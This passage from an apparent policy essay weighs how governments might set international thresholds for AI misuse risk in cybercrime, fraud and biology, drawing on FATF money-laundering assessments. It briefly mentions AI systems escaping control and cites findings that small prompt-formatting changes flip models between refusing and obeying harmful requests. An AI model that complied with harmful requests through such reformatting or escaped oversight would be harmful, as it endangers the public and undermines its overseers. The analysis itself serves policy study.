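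They compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in California's law, though the law's figure applies to a single incident and their totals cover a year. The total for public access exceeds $1 billion in every column. Most of the central estimate of $67.9 billion comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. Even if better defences offset all the losses from ordinary crime, about $18 billion would remain. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion, a developer would have to remove 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates.

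The figures for vetted customers are much less reliable. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers, but acknowledge that they have no measurements to support this. Vetting also works better in some countries than in others. A developer can check a German company against a public register, but may find little information in countries where companies can hide their owners.

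They give no numerical floor for biology, because sophisticated attacks have been too rare to supply the data. A test could substitute for those data if it covered the whole attack, several organisations had validated it and the best models didn't already pass it easily. No existing test meets all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest, but other organisations can't repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written plans by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful, but the samples were so small that the differences between models could be noise.

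Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible biological floor for use once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates to simulate thousands of attacks. A model would cross the floor if, for instance, it doubled the attacker's chance of success at the 90th percentile of those simulations, mainly by making it easier to acquire, prepare and spread the pathogen.

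Even then, a doubling would add different amounts of risk in different countries. If an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in a country with weak controls and a 1 in 10 million chance in another, doubling both adds a thousand times as much to the chance in the first country. If the agent is contagious, the country with weak controls would contribute far more to everyone's risk, even if every country applied the same floor.

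### What governments and developers have agreed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including the Chinese company now called Z.AI, promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. Kenya, India and Nigeria were among them, but China was not. One aim of the summit was to identify when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) that nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds. The developers each kept their promise separately, in their own wording.

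The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants governments to prohibit some uses or behaviours of AI outright. Its supporters can point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons instead of setting a tolerable amount. Governments could ban a particular use of AI in the same way, but banning a capability is harder because a model that can help a poisoner can also help a toxicologist.

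The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to publish yearly reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can't set a threshold. But it could estimate misuse attempts and harm in each region. Those estimates would serve smaller countries better than figures from a British survey scaled to the size of their economies.

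China and the United States have also discussed misuse. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a joint protocol in May 2026 that would aim to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The piece argues that the major powers already agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control.

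That agreement is limited, because California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, and agreeing that a danger exists doesn't settle how much of it to accept. GCSP also supports an international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations in training, at least ten times the EU's figure, combined with evidence of new capabilities. Governments could agree on such a threshold fairly quickly, but like the EU's, it would only identify which models need testing. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do and deliberately sets no computing threshold.

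Competition between developers gives a stronger reason for a common floor. If Google delayed a model to vet its customers while a rival sold an equally capable one to anybody, Google would lose business and criminals would use the rival's model. Anterola and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies towards the weakest safeguards on the market. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its policy will protect society only if other developers do about as much.

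This argument requires every developer in a market to follow the same rules, but those rules can differ between markets. Kenya could hold all developers to a stricter standard than Germany does without giving any of them an advantage in Kenya. A worldwide minimum standard is necessary when the harm crosses borders, or when governments weaken their limits to attract AI companies.

### Baselines, sovereignty and false precision

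Different baselines, as in the fraud example, count against a single threshold, and so do the local facts that assessors build into models that look universal. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) work through an example in which 10 ransomware gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed and each success does $800,000 of damage, for a total of about $102 million. To check whether this is realistic, they estimate that each gang member would earn perhaps $150,000 after costs and compare that with the roughly $30,000 a cybersecurity professional earns in Russia. The gang member would earn about five times the Russian wage, but no more than an ordinary job in the field pays in Western Europe. An assessor who applied the example to a country with Western European wages might have to assume fewer gangs.

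AI may shrink this difference between countries. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. If agents do most of the work, the number of attacks will depend less on how many skilled people a country has or what they could earn elsewhere. Countries will then differ mostly in how well victims can defend themselves and recover, where rich countries have the advantage.

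Another objection, based on sovereignty, is that a threshold set elsewhere may cut a country off from a tool it needs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that when a state lacks access to advanced models, its companies become less able to defend themselves against attackers and less productive than competitors abroad. In the fraud example, if B's banks could use the model to prevent $9 million of fraud a year, the net increase would fall from $18 million to $9 million, which is within B's limit. Anterola and colleagues leave such benefits out of their totals, so a threshold based on those totals would be too strict for countries that can use the model well for defense.

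The objection is less convincing for a pandemic agent. A government can fairly claim the right to decide how much risk of fraud its own citizens should bear, but not how much risk of a pandemic everyone else should bear. It can still insist on a say when other governments set the limit.

Critics can also dispute the numbers. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate for new AI-assisted attacks on large companies' networks at 60%, because Mythos Preview completed the British simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. They get 8.4% when they multiply a separate study's estimates of the chance of success at each step of a similar attack. They acknowledge that these two estimates of the same thing differ about sevenfold. Ziosi and colleagues warn that one dangerous capability can lead to a family of scenarios, and that reducing them to one score may encourage "premature closure".

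It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether a limit had worked. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that $1 billion of added harm would raise worldwide cybercrime by only 0.2%, and $100 billion would raise it by 20%. Because the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, nobody could detect the smaller rise, and even the larger one would be difficult to confirm.

Rough numbers can be enough for a decision when the margin is wide, as with public access to the strongest cyber models, but not for fine distinctions between countries. No available data could show that country A can tolerate a rise of 2 percentage points and country B only 1.67. The threefold difference between their banks is large enough to measure, so a regulator should focus mainly on differences of that size.

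### One threshold for everyone

Under the simplest design, governments would agree on one test and one threshold score, and any model that exceeded it would need the same safeguards everywhere. Companies would know what to expect, auditors could compare companies, and a small country wouldn't need its own experts.

The difficulty is choosing the score. For a pandemic capability, a strict score makes sense because a release anywhere endangers everyone. For fraud, any score will be too strict for A or too lax for B, and a worldwide average suits neither. If rich countries choose the score, they will probably set it with banks and hospitals like their own in mind.

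It is also hard to say what a shared score would protect people from when the companies using it have not decided what risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's policy 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because it has capability thresholds but no stated limit on the probability or severity of harm.

### Shared measurements with national limits

Under a second design, countries would share the tests but set their own limits. Levy and Perl propose separating limits from tests in this way for AI systems that fail by accident. A public authority first makes a value judgement about how often a system may fail and under what conditions. Engineers then use a standard statistical test to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, which doesn't require access to the system's internals.

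Their test can't measure misuse, because it samples random variations and an attacker looks for the one that works. But the division would still be useful, because AISI could report how often a model completes an attack, and Kenya could combine that result with its own figures for attempts and harm, then apply its own limit. The tests would have to specify the exact wording of each prompt, because in research that Levy and Perl cite, small formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases.

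Governments have tried something similar against money laundering, the disguising of money from crime. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and nearly every country now follows its 40 Recommendations as a member of FATF or of a regional body. Since 2012 each country has had to show that it understands its own laundering risks. According to FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance*, governments should require stricter measures where the risk is high and simpler ones where it is low. For example, a country that finds that criminals often launder money through casinos should supervise casinos closely, but it might let banks make fewer checks on small savings accounts.

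National assessments of money laundering risk have been disappointing. *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022) examined 11 that eight advanced countries published before 2020. Canada defined a threat as a person or group, while Singapore listed crimes as threats. Canada estimated the risk before any controls, and the Netherlands tried to estimate the risk that remained after them. Only the Dutch explained their methods properly. Most of the eight countries relied heavily on expert opinion without following established methods for collecting it.

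The countries also made little use of what they learned about criminals. Canada ranked a long list of crimes by importance but then assumed the same threat in every industry, so the ranking couldn't affect which industries looked riskiest. Only Switzerland used its findings about threats in its ratings, through a formula that Ferwerda and Reuter consider debatable. None of the eight countries based a policy recommendation on such findings. A later version of the study, *National assessments of money laundering risks*, concludes that no country showed "more than minimal competence at risk assessment".

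Ferwerda and Reuter studied only published documents, most of them first attempts, and several of the countries have since produced new ones. Governments may also know more than they publish. But these were rich countries with large financial sectors, so a country with a handful of specialists is unlikely to do better. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Governments Have a Clue About the Money Laundering Risks They Face?* (2022) describes the assessments as a "box-checking exercise", since most countries finish theirs shortly before FATF inspectors arrive.

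FATF's own inspectors have judged this more favorably. According to NGM's *FATF AML report*, they rated more than 80% of member countries as substantially or highly effective at understanding and responding to risk, but only 19% of the other countries they assessed. All eight countries in Ferwerda and Reuter's study are members. Either the governments know much more than their documents show, or inspectors give credit for having an assessment without checking how good it is.

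Better laws have not reliably led to better prevention either. FATF's *Effectiveness compliance standards* reports that 76% of countries have satisfactorily put the 40 Recommendations into law. Yet according to the Australian trade publication FST, 97% of 120 countries had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector.

An AI version of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) system would have one advantage, because tests of what a model can do hold in every country and money laundering has no equivalent. But governments would have to set stricter rules for national assessments than FATF does. FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Toolkit* notes that FATF's standards don't specify a format for a national assessment, or even strictly require one. For AI, each country could publish the same few estimates, each with a range: attempts per year, harm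 per success, and how much money its banks recover. Another government could then see why two countries had reached different conclusions.

Poorer countries would need help with this. Celik's *Lessons Learned from the First Generation of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* reports that the World Bank has supported national assessments of laundering through more than 100 projects. FATF can also pressure governments by publicly listing countries with weak controls, as it did with Kenya in February 2024. Foreign banks tend to be warier of customers from listed countries, so governments have a strong reason to get off the list. No organisation has similar leverage over national decisions about AI.

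National limits would not solve the pandemic problem. Even if each of 190 countries measured the same model correctly and set a limit that suited its own population, together they could accept far more risk than any of them would choose for the world.

### A common floor with stricter national rules

A third design would set a minimum for every country and let each one add to it. Anterola and colleagues propose this arrangement for companies, along with a shared way of measuring the minimum. For countries, the minimum would cover capabilities whose harm crosses borders, and national rules would deal with local harms such as B's fraud.

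Their proposed floor for cyberattacks shows that the details are hard to get right. A model would need extra safeguards once its success rate on the simulated network attack was distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of the rate's confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, even in a thousand attempts, so one lucky run would be enough. Requiring a lower end above 5%, for example, would fix this, but somebody would have to justify choosing 5%.

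Kimi K3, which has completed the attack once, would cross this floor as written, but its weights are already public. A floor would work for open-weight models only if developers applied it before release.

National additions have limits too. B could require developers to verify the identity of users there before letting them send thousands of messages, but this would slow down fraudsters in B and not those working from abroad. A government with no specialists might adopt the minimum standard and never add to it, which would leave the countries with the weakest banks and hospitals with only that minimum.

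Enforcement is weak everywhere. California can punish developers for breaking their own published policies, but not for falling short of a minimum standard shared by all companies. Anterola and colleagues think such a standard could be enforced through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's law. In either case, European or Californian officials would be enforcing a rule that also protects people in Kenya, who can't vote for them.

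For biology, governments could set a common minimum standard without a numerical threshold by agreeing on what developers must do. They could require every developer of an advanced model to test it before release, and to keep biological safeguards in place unless the tests rule out serious help to an attacker. Several companies already do this voluntarily, and a common rule would stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones.

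Governments could also agree on when to warn one another. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) proposes that some events should trigger an immediate alert before anyone has confirmed harm. These include a model giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the theft of a model's weights. The developer usually sees such an event first and may have no way of knowing what happens next in another country. Under such an agreement, even a country with a lax threshold would have to report an incident while others still had time to act.

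Such alerts would help less against fraud, because no single $200 loss in B would justify an international warning. Gomez and Machado suggest grouping related incidents and judging their combined harm. To spot B's 90,000 additional victims this way, officials would need reports in a common format from banks and several AI companies, and B would have to collect much of that information itself.
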